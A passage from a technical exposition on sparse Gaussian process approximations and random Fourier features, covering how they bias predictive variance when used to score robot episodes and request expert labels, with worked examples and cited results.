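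Rossi and colleagues question whether inducing points should be optimized. They instead place priors on the positions and kernel settings and sample both. With sampling, a FITC-style objective consistently beat the VFE-style one in their regression and classification tests. They attribute VFE's advantage under optimization to its trace term, which protects against overfitting, and argue that the priors now provide that protection. Each predicted reward becomes an average over many sampled models, which multiplies the compute needed to score a large pool.

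**Jitter.** Two nearly identical inducing points make $K_{uu}$ nearly singular, and its Cholesky factorization then fails or returns NaNs. The standard remedy is to add a small constant, the jitter, to the diagonal. A common choice is a millionth of the signal variance, which is ample in double precision but may be too small in single precision. When the inducing points crowd together, the largest eigenvalue of $K_{uu}$ can approach $m$ times the signal variance, so for $m = 1{,}000$ a relative rounding error of $6 \times 10^{-8}$ amounts to $6 \times 10^{-5}$ of the signal variance. If training succeeds only with a jitter near the noise variance, the inducing points are too close together, and the solution is to use fewer of them.

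**Whitening.** An SVGP trains $q(u)$ and the kernel settings together. When the length scale changes, the prior covariance $K_{uu}$ changes too, and the current $a$ and $S$ fit it badly. The objective drops each time this happens, which slows training. Whitening writes $u = Lv$, where $L$ is the Cholesky factor of $K_{uu}$, and trains the mean and covariance of $v$, whose prior is a standard Gaussian for every kernel setting. Because $q(u)$ can still represent the same set of distributions, whitening affects the speed of training but not the best attainable predictions. It is the default in popular software packages.

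**Natural gradients.** Ordinary gradient methods treat the entries of $S$ as unrelated numbers. A natural gradient step takes into account how much each change alters the distribution itself. For Gaussian noise and step size $\gamma$, it is a weighted average of the old inverse covariance and the one that the batch implies:

$$S^{-1}\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,S^{-1}+\gamma\left[K_{uu}^{-1}+\frac{n}{b\,\sigma_n^2}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}K_{uu}^{-1}k_{ui}k_{iu}K_{uu}^{-1}\right].$$

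With all the labels in the batch and $\gamma = 1$, a single step reaches the best $S$. With a batch of 1,000 out of 200,000 labels, the same step size would count each label in the batch 200 times and discard the information from all the others. The objective then jumps from step to step, and the variance is too low around the latest batch and too high elsewhere. A step size near 0.1 is a common compromise. People usually train the kernel settings and inducing points with Adam, a gradient method that adapts its own step sizes.

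**Stopping.** Minibatch estimates of the bound are too noisy to show convergence, so the bound should be computed on all the labels every so often. For Gaussian noise, a better check is to compare this full bound with the VFE objective at the current kernel settings and inducing points. The VFE objective is the highest value the SVGP bound can reach there, so the gap measures how far $q(u)$ is from its optimum. Stopping when the predicted means settle is often too early for a scorer, because $S$ starts at the prior covariance and may still be shrinking, which leaves the variance near the labels too high. The objective can also flatten at a local optimum that isn't the best one, so it is worth running two or three different starts and comparing their length scales.

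### Tighter bounds and faster training

In the VFE approximation, the labels update the distribution of $u$, but the distribution of the function given $u$ stays the same as in the prior. *Sparse Orthogonal Variational Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2019) relaxes this assumption to derive a tighter bound, but computing it takes memory proportional to $n^2$ and time proportional to $mn^2$, which rules it out for 200,000 labels.

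Two papers from 2025 found a version that costs no more than VFE. Titsias's *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) replaces the trace term with a logarithm:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{new}}=\log\mathcal{N}(y;0,Q+\sigma_n^2I)-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\log\!\left(1+\frac{r_i}{\sigma_n^2}\right).$$

The new penalty is never larger than the old one because $\log(1+x) \le x$, and the expression is still a lower bound. In the one-label example, the penalty falls from 5 to 1.2, and the bound equals the exact value of −0.97. *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes* (2025), by Bui, Ashman and Turner, multiplies each remaining variance by a factor $m_i$, whose best value is $\sigma_n^2/(\sigma_n^2 + r_i)$. The paper also gives forms for minibatches and non-Gaussian labels.

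The gain depends on how large the remainder is relative to the noise variance. With 200,000 labels, a noise variance of 0.1 and an average remainder of 0.01, the new bound lowers the penalty from 10,000 to about 9,500, or 5 percent. With an average remainder of 0.1, the penalty falls from 100,000 to about 69,000. The new bound therefore matters most when there are too few inducing points, which is when fitting with the VFE objective inflates the noise variance to reduce the penalty.

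Bui and Titsias tightened the bound further by dividing the labels into blocks and accounting for the correlations among the remainders within each block. With blocks of $m$ labels, a training step still costs on the order of $m^3$. Hoxha and Paulin (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Block Selection for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, asked which labels should share a block. A random partition puts most correlated pairs in different blocks. Their algorithm assigns each label to its nearest inducing point, arranges the inducing points in a chain of neighbors and cuts the resulting sequence into equal blocks. They compared the objectives on 5,000 labels from a simulated robot arm, with 512 inducing points and blocks of 500:

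| Training objective | Test error (RMSE) | Negative log predictive density |
|---|---|---|
| VFE | 0.229 | −0.041 |
| Logarithm in place of the trace | 0.205 | −0.146 |
| Random blocks | 0.197 | −0.179 |
| Selected blocks | 0.185 | −0.240 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.151 | −0.618 |

Lower is better in both columns, and the second also penalizes a variance that is too large or too small. Selecting the blocks took 6 milliseconds per partition. A slower method that works from the full matrix of remainders took about a second and did slightly better, with an error of 0.179. In predictive density, the selected blocks closed about a third of the gap between VFE and the exact model, and the slower method closed less than half of it. An exact factorization for 5,000 labels takes a fraction of a second, so the exact model is the right choice at that size. The table is useful for showing how much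 worse the approximations predict.

None of these bounds changes the formula for the mean, so the predicted rewards improve only because training finds better kernel settings, inducing points and noise variance. Following the new posterior strictly does change the variance formula, adding a correction that subtracts the variance nearby labels explain in the new episode's remainder. The exact correction involves all $n$ labels. Bui and Titsias drop it and predict with the ordinary SVGP formula, citing evidence that this does not hurt accuracy. Hoxha and Paulin keep an approximation that uses the closest block. When they removed it from their model with selected blocks, the error stayed at 0.185 and the predictive density worsened from −0.240 to −0.158. About three fifths of the improvement in predictive density over VFE therefore came from better settings, and the rest from the corrected variance.

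That suggests a low-compute approach of training with a tighter bound and then using the learned settings in a plain SVGP. Hoxha and Paulin tested it in 32 displayed combinations of kernel, data set and number of inducing points. Settings from selected blocks gave the lowest error in all 32, but the best predictive density in only 19. The other 13 all had 256 inducing points or fewer. In those small models, the transfer can lose part of the gain in the variance, which scoring depends on, so the variance needs checking again afterward.

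Their blocks also caused a training problem. Each selected block contains labels from one small region, so a minibatch made of a single block covers only that region. Hoxha and Paulin fixed this by drawing the labels at random and sampling the blocks separately for the penalty. Step labels would need the same separation if the blocks were whole episodes, which is a natural choice.

Cortinovis and colleagues worked on speed rather than the quality of the approximation. The Cholesky factorization is sequential and needs high precision, while graphics processors are fastest at large matrix multiplications in low precision. Their method starts from a restricted form of SVGP whose variance is $k(x_*,x_*) - k_{*u}\tilde K^{-1}k_{u*}$, where $\tilde K$ is $K_{uu}$ plus a positive diagonal matrix. The diagonal makes jitter unnecessary. The method then replaces $\tilde K^{-1}$ with $2T - T\tilde KT$,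 where $T$ is an auxiliary matrix that natural gradient steps keep close to the inverse.

Training was up to 1.4 times faster than the whitened SVGP and up to 2.5 times faster than the restricted form with a Cholesky factorization. Predictive density was similar on one regression data set and better on the other, except with the smallest number of inducing points. The time per step still grows with $m^3$. The restricted form of $S$ can also reduce accuracy. On the digit images with the patch kernel, it misclassified 1.53 percent, compared with 1.31 percent for the whitened SVGP.

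For a scorer, the direction of the error matters more than speed. The matrix $2T - T\tilde KT$ never exceeds the true inverse, so an inaccurate $T$ can only make the predictive variance too large. A poorly converged model of this kind would send the expert more episodes than necessary, but the error in $T$ could not cause it to miss a far episode.

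## How inducing points change the predictive variance

With an exact Gaussian process, a high variance means that the expert has scored nothing similar. Inducing points add a second cause, because an episode can also be far from the points that carry the information. The SVGP variance formula, with $S$ again the covariance of $q(u)$, has two parts:

$$s^2(x_*) = \underbrace{k(x_*,x_*) - k_{*u}K_{uu}^{-1}k_{u*}}_{\text{unexplained}} \;+\; \underbrace{k_{*u}K_{uu}^{-1}S\,K_{uu}^{-1}k_{u*}}_{\text{inherited}}.$$

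The unexplained part is the remainder at the new episode. It depends only on the kernel and the locations of the inducing points, so adding labels cannot reduce it. The inherited part is the model's uncertainty about the inducing rewards, which the kernel carries over to the new episode.

The labels enter through $S$. For VFE, DTC and a fully trained SVGP with Gaussian noise, Cheema and Rasmussen (2023), in *Integrated Variational Fourier Features for Fast Spatial Modelling with Gaussian Processes*, give the inverse of $S$, which expands to

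$$S^{-1} = K_{uu}^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\,K_{uu}^{-1}K_{uf}K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}.$$

This inverse is the posterior precision of the inducing rewards. The prior contributes $K_{uu}^{-1}$, and each label adds a term. FITC uses the same expression but gives label $i$ a noise variance of $\sigma_n^2 + r_i$, where $r_i$ is the prior variance at that label that the inducing rewards don't explain.

At an episode far from both the labeled episodes and the inducing points, $k_{*u}$ is close to zero, so the inherited part approaches zero and the unexplained part approaches the signal variance. If an inducing point is nearby but no label is, the unexplained part is small, but $S$ is still close to the prior covariance there, so the inherited part makes up the difference. DTC, FITC, VFE and SVGP therefore return to the signal variance in both cases. The subset of regressors lacks the unexplained part,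 so its variance vanishes far from the inducing points.

### Three episodes by hand

Suppose the expert has scored episodes A and B, and the kernel value between them is 0.5. Episode C comes from the pool and has a kernel value of zero with both. The signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the only inducing point is at A.

| Episode | Exact | VFE, DTC, trained SVGP | FITC | Subset of regressors |
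|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (scored, inducing point) | 0.089 | 0.074 | 0.089 | 0.074 |
| B (scored) | 0.089 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.019 |
| C (far) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the exact model, A's score alone would reduce the variance at A from 1 to 0.091, and adding B's score reduces it to 0.089. The layout is symmetric, so the variance at B is also 0.089. Neither score gives any information about C.

VFE has no unexplained part at A because the inducing point is there. The inverse of $S$ is 1 from the prior, plus 10 from A's score and 2.5 from B's, so the variance is $1/13.5 = 0.074$. The 2.5 is too high. Even if A's reward were known, B's reward would still have a variance of 0.75, so B's score is half of A's reward plus noise with a variance of 0.85. It should contribute $0.25/0.85 = 0.29$, but VFE includes only the label noise. FITC uses 0.85 and gets the exact answer at A. Rossi and colleagues cite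 earlier work that found FITC's predictive distribution more accurate than VFE's, as it is at A.

At B, the unexplained part is $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and the inherited part is a quarter of 0.074, so the variance is 0.77. This is nearly nine times the exact variance, even though the expert has scored B. The high variance wrongly suggests that B has no label, although the predicted reward there is in fact poor. If the scores, after subtracting the average, were 0 for A and 1 for B, the exact model would predict 0.89 at B and VFE only 0.19, because a single inducing point at A cannot retain most of the information in B's score.

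At C, VFE's variance is 1, the same as the exact model's, so it still shows that the prediction is uncertain. The subset of regressors predicts a reward of zero with zero variance, as if C were certain to be an average episode. It is also badly overconfident at B, where it predicts 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The exact prediction is five of those standard deviations away.

Another score for B or C would not correct VFE's variance there. If the expert scores C and the inducing point stays at A, the variance at C remains 1 because C's score doesn't affect the model. A procedure that always sends the highest-variance episode to the expert would therefore select C forever. Every newly scored episode needs an inducing point nearby, and the simplest choice is the episode itself. With inducing points at both A and B, all of VFE's numbers in the table become exact.

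VFE's overconfidence at an inducing point can be much worse than 0.074 against 0.089. Suppose the expert has scored 100 episodes nearly identical to B but has not scored A, and the only inducing point is still at A. Each score adds 2.5 to the inverse of $S$, so VFE's variance at A is $1/251 = 0.004$, while the exact value is 0.75. FITC is little better, at 0.033, because it treats the 100 copies of the same leftover reward as independent. If the kernel value between A and the scored episodes is only 0.1, the exact variance at A is 0.99 and VFE's is still only 0.09. Adding an inducing point at B fixes this, and the trace term in the VFE objective heavily penalizes having the only one at A. The problem can still arise when someone fixes the inducing points at pool episodes or when the optimizer gets stuck.

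### Which methods lose variance far from the data

The decomposition shows that the subset of regressors underestimates the variance of points far from the inducing points, but DTC does not. DTC's variance far from every inducing point is the signal variance, consistent with the table, where DTC gives the correct variance at C. *Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching* (Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues, 2019), which studies a learner that repeatedly picks one of many options and sees a noisy reward, states in its introduction that both methods underestimate this variance. Later, the paper attributes the loss of variance to the subset of regressors and describes DTC's formula as a heuristic that prevents it. The paper's own algorithm uses the DTC formula.

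They also name a second source of lost variance: a model with few degrees of freedom becomes overconfident once it has more labels than degrees of freedom. The 100 copies of B are an example of this in DTC and VFE. This overconfidence is the main danger in models built from random features.

When choosing software, it is therefore safer to check that the predictive formula includes the exact prior variance $k(x_*,x_*)$ than to rely on the method's name. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 120 noisy samples of a one-dimensional curve. The subset of regressors became overconfident beyond the data, while VFE and SVGP stayed close to the exact model. Structured kernel interpolation, which puts inducing points on a regular grid to save computation, builds on the subset of regressors and so has the same fault. Later versions add a diagonal correction.

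An ordinary held-out test can miss the fault. Huggins, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Inference with Finite-data Mean and Variance Guarantees*, measured how far several approximations were from the exact mean and standard deviation on one synthetic and five real data sets. On the real data, the subset of regressors had surprisingly small errors in the standard deviation, although its means were worse. The test points came from the same data sets as the training points, so most of them had labeled neighbors, and an episode like C would not have been among them.

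### Biased noise and the warning threshold

So far the kernel settings have been fixed. In practice an optimizer chooses them, and Bauer and colleagues found that FITC lowers the fitted noise variance while VFE raises it.

FITC treats $r_i$ as extra noise, so when a score is far from the predicted curve, it can leave that region without an inducing point and let $r_i$ absorb the deviation. Then $\sigma_n^2$ no longer has to account for the deviation, and lowering it improves the objective. VFE cannot use $r_i$ this way. The matrix $Q$ has rank at most $m$, so only the noise can account for variation in the scores in the remaining $n-m$ directions. A larger noise variance also shrinks the trace penalty.

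Bauer and colleagues searched by hand for the settings that optimize FITC's training objective, using 100 points from a one-dimensional data set and 8 inducing points. The fitted noise was practically zero, while the exact model's noise standard deviation was 0.274. FITC's mean still looked sensible and the data lay within its error bars, so a plot would not have revealed the problem. VFE matched the exact model's predictions almost perfectly.

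They also started both methods with an inducing point on each of 100 labels, where both agree with the exact model and the negative log marginal likelihood is 33.89. After further optimization, VFE stayed there, but FITC moved to 28.39 by stacking inducing points on top of one another. Stacked points count as a single point, so this in effect removed some of them and restored FITC's extra noise. The exact model cannot go below 33.89 at those settings, so the lower value is not a better fit to it. More inducing points can therefore make FITC worse. In a test with 1,024 labels drawn from a four-dimensional Gaussian process, FITC's predictive probabilities first improved with $m$, then worsened while the noise was far too low, and recovered only when $m$ was large. VFE approached the exact model steadily.

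VFE's own weakness shows up in a data set with 32 features and 7,168 labels. Bauer and colleagues used 40 inducing points and reported one representative run:

| Method | Fitted noise standard deviation | Test error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model on 2,048 of the labels | 0.196 | 0.209 |
| FITC | 0.004 | 0.212 |
| VFE | 1 | 0.979 |
| VFE, kernel settings frozen at first | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| VFE, started from FITC's solution | 0.213 | 0.212 |

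In the third row, VFE has treated all the variation in the scores as noise and learned nothing. The optimizer failed, because the solution in the last row has a much better VFE objective. Bauer and colleagues recommend VFE with careful initialization, several restarts and a comparison with FITC's solution.

These biases matter for any threshold set as a multiple of the noise standard deviation, like the grasping robot's rule for requesting ratings. If the multiple is 1.3 and the signal standard deviation is 1, the exact model's noise of 0.196 gives a threshold of 0.25. FITC's noise of 0.004 gives a threshold of 0.005, which almost every episode in the pool exceeds. VFE's failed fit gives a threshold of 1.3. The predictive standard deviation is never larger than the signal standard deviation, so the robot would never request another rating, even if its thumb broke.

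A threshold on the ratio $s^2/\sigma_f^2$ avoids the worst of this, because the ratio stays close to 1 at an episode far from the labels, whatever the noise variance. A biased noise estimate still distorts the ratio near the labels. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, a single score leaves a variance of 0.09 at its own episode. If VFE inflates the noise variance to 0.5, the score leaves 0.33, and a threshold of 0.3 would flag an episode the expert has already scored. If FITC shrinks the noise variance to almost nothing, a single careless score leaves almost no variance, so the episode appears to need no more scores.

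If the expert scores some episodes twice, half the mean squared difference between the paired scores estimates the noise variance without any model. With 20 pairs, the standard error is about 32 percent, which is precise enough to catch either extreme in the table. Holding the noise at this estimate during training removes the bias from $\sigma_n^2$, but VFE can then reduce the trace penalty by lengthening the length scale or lowering the signal variance. Either change would weaken the warning, so both hyperparameters need checking too.

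### Where to put the inducing points

With a few hundred labels, every labeled episode can be an inducing point. Their placement matters when there are 200,000 step labels but room for perhaps 1,000 inducing points.

Inducing points are usually chosen by clustering. The k-means algorithm chooses centers that keep the total squared distance to the data small, so it places most of them where labels are dense. Suppose the gripper dropped the box in 50 of the 200,000 labeled steps. These steps add so little to the total that they may get no center. Their unexplained part then stays close to the signal variance, the expert's labels for dropped boxes have almost no effect on the model's predictions, and every dropped box in the pool raises an alarm. The largest values of $r_i$ are a better check for this problem than the average over all labels, because 50 labels with $r_i = 1$ raise the average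 by only 0.00025.

Calandriello and colleagues choose inducing points by their variance instead. After each new observation, their algorithm includes each labeled input with a probability proportional to its current predictive variance, measured in units of the noise variance. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, an isolated label has a relative variance of 0.91. Each of 100 nearly identical labels has 0.01, so together they have about the same weight as the isolated one. The method therefore allocates inducing points to distinct kinds of behavior, however many times each was labeled. Computing exact variances would require the full calculation that the approximation is meant to avoid, so the algorithm uses the variances from its previous set of inducing points.

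The effective dimension is the sum of the relative variances over the labels, which equals the sum of $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma_n^2)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the kernel matrix. For A and B, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so the effective dimension is $0.94 + 0.83 = 1.77$. Adding the two exact variances of 0.089 and dividing by 0.1 gives the same number, up to rounding. The two scores therefore determine nearly two directions, but a single inducing point can represent only one.

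Calandriello and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this sampling keeps the approximate variance of every candidate within a factor $\alpha$ of the exact variance, in both directions. This rules out both lost warnings and large false alarms. The result holds for any inputs and any kernel with a bounded prior variance. For $\alpha = 3$, a far episode would keep at least a third of the signal variance.

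The number of inducing points grows with the effective dimension and not directly with the number of labels, but the theorem's constants are large. For $\alpha = 3$, 200,000 labels and a failure probability of 5 percent, the multiplier on the relative variance has to be about 1,200. An effective dimension of 50 would require up to 60,000 inducing points. A user with room for 1,000 has to choose a much smaller multiplier, which the theorem does not cover.

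A determinantal point process selects a set of inducing points jointly, with probability proportional to the determinant of $K_{uu}$. For two points and a signal variance of 1, the determinant is 1 if they are uncorrelated, 0.75 if their kernel value is 0.5, and 0.02 if it is 0.99, so the method almost never selects near-duplicates. Cheema and Rasmussen report that this sampling works well and that optimizing the positions afterwards is usually not worth the extra computation. Because the determinant depends on the length scale, the positions must be resampled as the kernel settings change. Rossi and colleagues obtained a similar effect by using the determinant as a prior on the positions, which spread the points evenly.

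All these methods should choose their inducing points from the labeled inputs. An inducing point in an unlabeled part of the pool does not help VFE, because the variance there is already close to the signal variance. It can also do harm if the labeled inputs lack inducing points, as the example with 100 copies of B showed.

### How many points are enough

The main theoretical results compare the approximate and exact posteriors using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals the gap between the VFE bound and the exact log marginal likelihood. All of these results assume the same kernel settings for both models, so they do not rule out a length scale that is wrong in both.

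Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, showed that if the KL divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors is at most 0.1, then at every input the approximate mean is within 0.45 exact posterior standard deviations of the exact mean, and the approximate variance is between 23 and 177 percent of the exact variance. To get the variance within 10 percent, the divergence has to be below about 0.002. These bounds also apply to far episodes and to episodes from a policy the expert has never seen.

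Burt and colleagues also related the divergence to $t = \mathrm{tr}(K-Q)$, the sum of the $r_i$. If the scores come from the assumed model and the inducing points were placed without using them, the expected divergence is between $t/(2\sigma_n^2)$ and $t/\sigma_n^2$. The lower limit is the trace penalty in the VFE objective, so the penalty of 10,000 in the earlier example with 200,000 labels means an expected divergence between 10,000 and 20,000. For the upper limit to be 0.1, the average $r_i$ would have to be 0.00000005. A fit that people would call good can therefore be far outside the range where the guarantee holds. Its variances may still be accurate, because the divergence adds up errors over the whole function, but the theorem does not guarantee the variance for any single episode.

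For a particular data set, the divergence can be bounded without the exact model. The following upper bound on the log marginal likelihood, which Burt and colleagues credit to Titsias, takes time proportional to $nm^2$:

$$\mathcal{U} = -\tfrac12\log\lvert Q+\sigma_n^2I\rvert - \tfrac12\,y^\top\big(Q+(t+\sigma_n^2)I\big)^{-1}y - \tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The divergence is at most $\mathcal{U}$ minus the VFE bound. In the example with scores 0 and 1 for A and B, this difference is 7.3 and the true divergence is 6.3. Both are large, so the difference rightly gives no guarantee that the variance at B is accurate. Burt and colleagues suggest adding inducing points until the difference is small. They warn against stopping just because one more point hardly raises the VFE bound, since that point may be badly placed, or several more may be needed before the bound improves.

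How fast $m$ must grow with the number of labels $n$ depends on the kernel and the inputs. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2019), in *Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression*, first proved that $m$ can grow more slowly than $n$. For the squared exponential kernel and $d$ normally distributed features, $m$ proportional to $(\log n)^d$ is enough to make the divergence arbitrarily small with high probability. The 2020 paper adds lower bounds with the same dependence on $n$, so in this case placing the inducing points better would not improve the rate.

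For 200,000 labels, $(\log n)^d$ is about 150 with two features, 1,800 with three, 22,000 with four and 270,000 with five. These figures leave out the constant factor, but the growth is fast enough to make the result useless in practice for 100 independent features. The result is useful when a few features matter and the rest have long length scales. The proof also assumes that the labeled inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. Scored episodes from a single policy may come close to that, but consecutive steps within an episode do not.

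How well inducing points approximate the kernel matrix depends on the inputs. If all labeled episodes have the same features, one inducing point reproduces the matrix exactly. If they are all many length scales apart, the matrix is nearly diagonal and no low-rank matrix approximates it well. An expert who deliberately scores varied episodes moves the data toward the second case, in which each label needs its own inducing point. A fixed set of inducing points also gets worse as labels accumulate. Burt and colleagues found that with 30 inducing points, the divergence kept rising as they added data.

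Huggins and colleagues object to the KL divergence as a measure of approximation quality. They constructed pairs of one-dimensional Gaussians to show how large the errors can be. In the pair with a divergence of 5, the approximate mean is off by 148 of the approximation's own standard deviations, and the approximate variance is about 22,000 times too small. This doesn't contradict the result of Burt and colleagues, which requires a divergence of at most 0.1. At 0.1, the same construction gives a mean error of 0.47 standard deviations and a variance 18 percent too small. Under both papers' results, a moderate divergence guarantees very little about the mean or variance.

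Huggins and colleagues instead minimize the preconditioned Fisher divergence, which compares how the log densities of the exact and approximate posteriors change from one function to the next. If this divergence, multiplied by a constant, equals $\varepsilon$, then at every input the mean is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the standard deviation by at most $2.45\,\varepsilon$, both measured in signal standard deviations. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an episode far from the training data would keep at least three quarters of its standard deviation, which is enough to show that its score is uncertain.

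The constant is finite only if an auxiliary distribution has heavy enough tails to cover the exact posterior. A Gaussian process fitted to a random subset of the labels satisfies this condition. According to the paper, $\varepsilon$ is hard to compute in practice, so a user can minimize the measure but does not learn how large the remaining error is. The experiments instead used an auxiliary distribution based on the subset of regressors because it worked better in preliminary tests.

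Huggins and colleagues compared their method with VFE on training sets of 1,000 to 8,000 points, small enough to run the exact model as a reference. The two methods had similar errors in the mean and standard deviation, but VFE did better with many inducing points, once the errors were below 0.001. VFE took 4.5 times as long as the new method on average. In some runs, VFE had a small KL divergence but worse means and standard deviations than the new method, so this weakness of the KL divergence also appears on real data.

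## Random Fourier features and the loss of variance far from the labels

Random Fourier features turn each input into a list of $D$ numbers whose inner products approximate the kernel values, so Gaussian process regression becomes linear regression on $D$ columns. Rahimi and Recht introduced the method in 2007. It has no inducing points to place or train, and it makes episode totals fast to score. Its weakness is that the variance at an episode shrinks as labels accumulate, even when none of them is nearby.

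### From a kernel to a list of cosines

By Bochner's theorem, every continuous stationary kernel is a mixture of cosine waves of different frequencies, with weights that are never negative. Once the kernel is scaled to equal 1 at distance zero, the weights add up to 1 and form a probability distribution over frequencies $\omega$. The kernel is then an average over that distribution:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2\;\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\cos\big(\omega^\top(x-x')\big)\big].$$

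For the squared exponential kernel, each coordinate of $\omega$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\ell$, so a short length scale $\ell$ gives high-frequency waves. Rougher kernels give more weight to very high frequencies.

Rahimi and Recht replaced the average with a random sample. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw $D$ frequencies $\omega_j$ from the distribution and $D$ phases $b_j$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and keep them fixed.
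2. Turn every input into a vector $\varphi(x)$ with entries $\varphi_j(x) = \sigma_f\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\omega_j^\top x + b_j)$.
3. Write the reward as $f(x) = \varphi(x)^\top w$, where the $D$ weights in $w$ have independent standard Gaussian priors.
4. Fit the weights to the expert's scores by Bayesian linear regression.

The second step works because the product $2\cos(\omega^\top x+b)\cos(\omega^\top x'+b)$ equals $\cos(\omega^\top(x-x'))$ plus a term that averages to zero over the random phase. Let $\Phi$ be the $n \times D$ matrix whose rows are the vectors of the labeled episodes, and let $B = \Phi^\top\Phi + \sigma_n^2 I$. The predictions for a new episode with vector $\varphi_*$ are

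$$\mu(x_*) = \varphi_*^\top B^{-1}\Phi^\top y, \qquad s^2(x_*) = \sigma_n^2\,\varphi_*^\top B^{-1}\varphi_*.$$

Forming $\Phi^\top\Phi$ takes $nD^2$ operations, and factoring $B$ takes $D^3/3$. With 200,000 step labels and $D = 2{,}000$, the two together take 0.8 seconds on the machine assumed earlier, where the exact factorization took 45 minutes. The matrix $B$ fills 32 MB. Each variance takes about four million operations, so computing the variances for all hundred million steps in the pool takes about seven minutes. Adding a label takes time proportional to $D^2$.

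With 200 labels and one vector per episode, the method saves no computation because the exact model factors a 200 × 200 matrix, whereas $B$ is 2,000 × 2,000.

Training the length scale $\ell$ requires recomputing the features at every trial value. The usual approach is to draw standard Gaussian numbers once and divide them by each trial $\ell$ to get the frequencies. If a program drew new numbers every time, the marginal likelihood would jump at random between evaluations, and the optimizer could not follow it.

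### Episode totals

Suppose the expert scores only the total of an episode's 1,000 step rewards. Since the reward of a step is $\varphi(x_{it})^\top w$, the score is

$$y_i = \psi_i^\top w + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \psi_i = \sum_{t=1}^{1000}\varphi(x_{it}).$$

An episode's vector $\psi_i$ is the sum of its steps' vectors, and it replaces $\varphi(x_i)$ in the regression, which is otherwise unchanged. The inner product $\psi_i^\top\psi_j$ equals the sum of the one million approximate kernel values between the steps of episodes $i$ and $j$, so none of them has to be computed individually.

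With 2,000 features, an episode takes two million cosines. The whole pool takes $2 \times 10^{11}$ cosines, or about a minute at 300 operations per cosine, compared with 100 minutes for the exact model. An episode ten times longer takes ten times the work, instead of a hundred times as in the exact model. The summed feature vectors for the whole pool fill 1.6 GB, so after the expert scores another episode, the program can rescore the pool in under a second without rereading the steps. The fitted weights also give a reward for each step, and these rewards add up to the episode's predicted total.

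*On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (Sutherland and Schneider, 2015) describes the same shortcut for comparing sets, such as images treated as sets of patches or documents as sets of words. The method averages each set's feature vectors instead of summing them.

### How large the kernel error is

With a finite number of frequencies, the inner product equals the kernel only on average. Sutherland and Schneider derived the exact variance of the error for two versions of the features. The random-phase version is the one described above. The sine–cosine version uses $D/2$ frequencies, takes both the sine and the cosine of each, and needs no phases. Write $\rho(\Delta)$ for the correlation between two episodes separated by $\Delta$. As a fraction of the signal variance, the error has variance

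$$\frac1D\Big[1+\tfrac12\rho(2\Delta)-\rho(\Delta)^2\Big]\ \text{(random phases)}, \qquad \frac1D\Big[1+\rho(2\Delta)-2\rho(\Delta)^2\Big]\ \text{(sine–cosine)}.$$

When two episodes are far apart, the correlations are close to zero and both versions have a typical error of $1/\sqrt D$. With 2,000 features that is 0.022, twice the true correlation between episodes three length scales apart. Halving the error takes four times as many features. The running case has 20 million pairs of labeled and unlabeled episodes, and the largest error among them can reach about 0.12, close to the true correlation at two length scales.

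The sine–cosine version is more accurate than the random-phase version at short distances. It reproduces the prior variance of every episode exactly, because the squares of a sine and a cosine add up to 1, while the random-phase version is off by about 1.6 percent when $D$ is 2,000. For the squared exponential kernel, Sutherland and Schneider proved that the sine–cosine version is never worse at any distance. Of the first 100 papers citing Rahimi and Recht that they found in a search, 15 used the sine–cosine version or an equivalent, 14 used random phases and 28 did not specify. The three machine learning libraries they knew of all used random phases.

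For episode totals, the typical error in the covariance between two unrelated episodes is also about $1/\sqrt D$ of their prior variance. This holds whether an episode's steps are nearly identical or uncorrelated.

### Why the warning fades

An error of 0.022 in one kernel value is harmless, but the variance formula subtracts the squared errors, which add up over the labels instead of canceling.

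In the extreme case, $D = 2$, the features are the sine and cosine of one frequency, so every reward function the model can represent is a single wave of unknown height and phase. Two accurate scores at different points of the wave determine it, and the variance drops to almost zero at every episode, however far from the labels. A cosine doesn't fade with distance as a kernel function centered on an inducing point does, so labels that determine its weight also determine its contribution across the whole feature space. With 2,000 cosines, labels on about 2,000 sufficiently different episodes have a similar effect.

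The loss can be estimated for any number of labels. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ be the eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, with eigenvectors $v_j$. The nonzero ones are also the eigenvalues of the approximate kernel matrix of the labels. The variance formula splits into one term for each direction:

$$s^2(x_*) = \sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\lambda_j+\sigma_n^2}\,(v_j^\top\varphi_*)^2.$$

A direction that the labels have not touched has $\lambda_j = 0$ and keeps its full prior variance. A direction with a large $\lambda_j$ keeps almost none. Now average over far episodes spread across a region many length scales wide. Over such a region the cosines are uncorrelated with one another, so every direction holds an equal share $\sigma_f^2/D$ of the signal variance. The average share of the signal variance that a far episode keeps is therefore

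$$1-\frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{D}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\sigma_n^2}.$$

$d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension of the labels under the approximate kernel, and it cannot exceed $D$. An exact Gaussian process would keep all of its variance far from the labels, a share of 1.

This formula and the table below are original estimates, not published results. The table assumes 2,000 features, a signal variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1, fixed kernel settings, and labels uncorrelated with one another under the exact kernel. It also assumes that the true rewards come from the exact Gaussian process and the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices.

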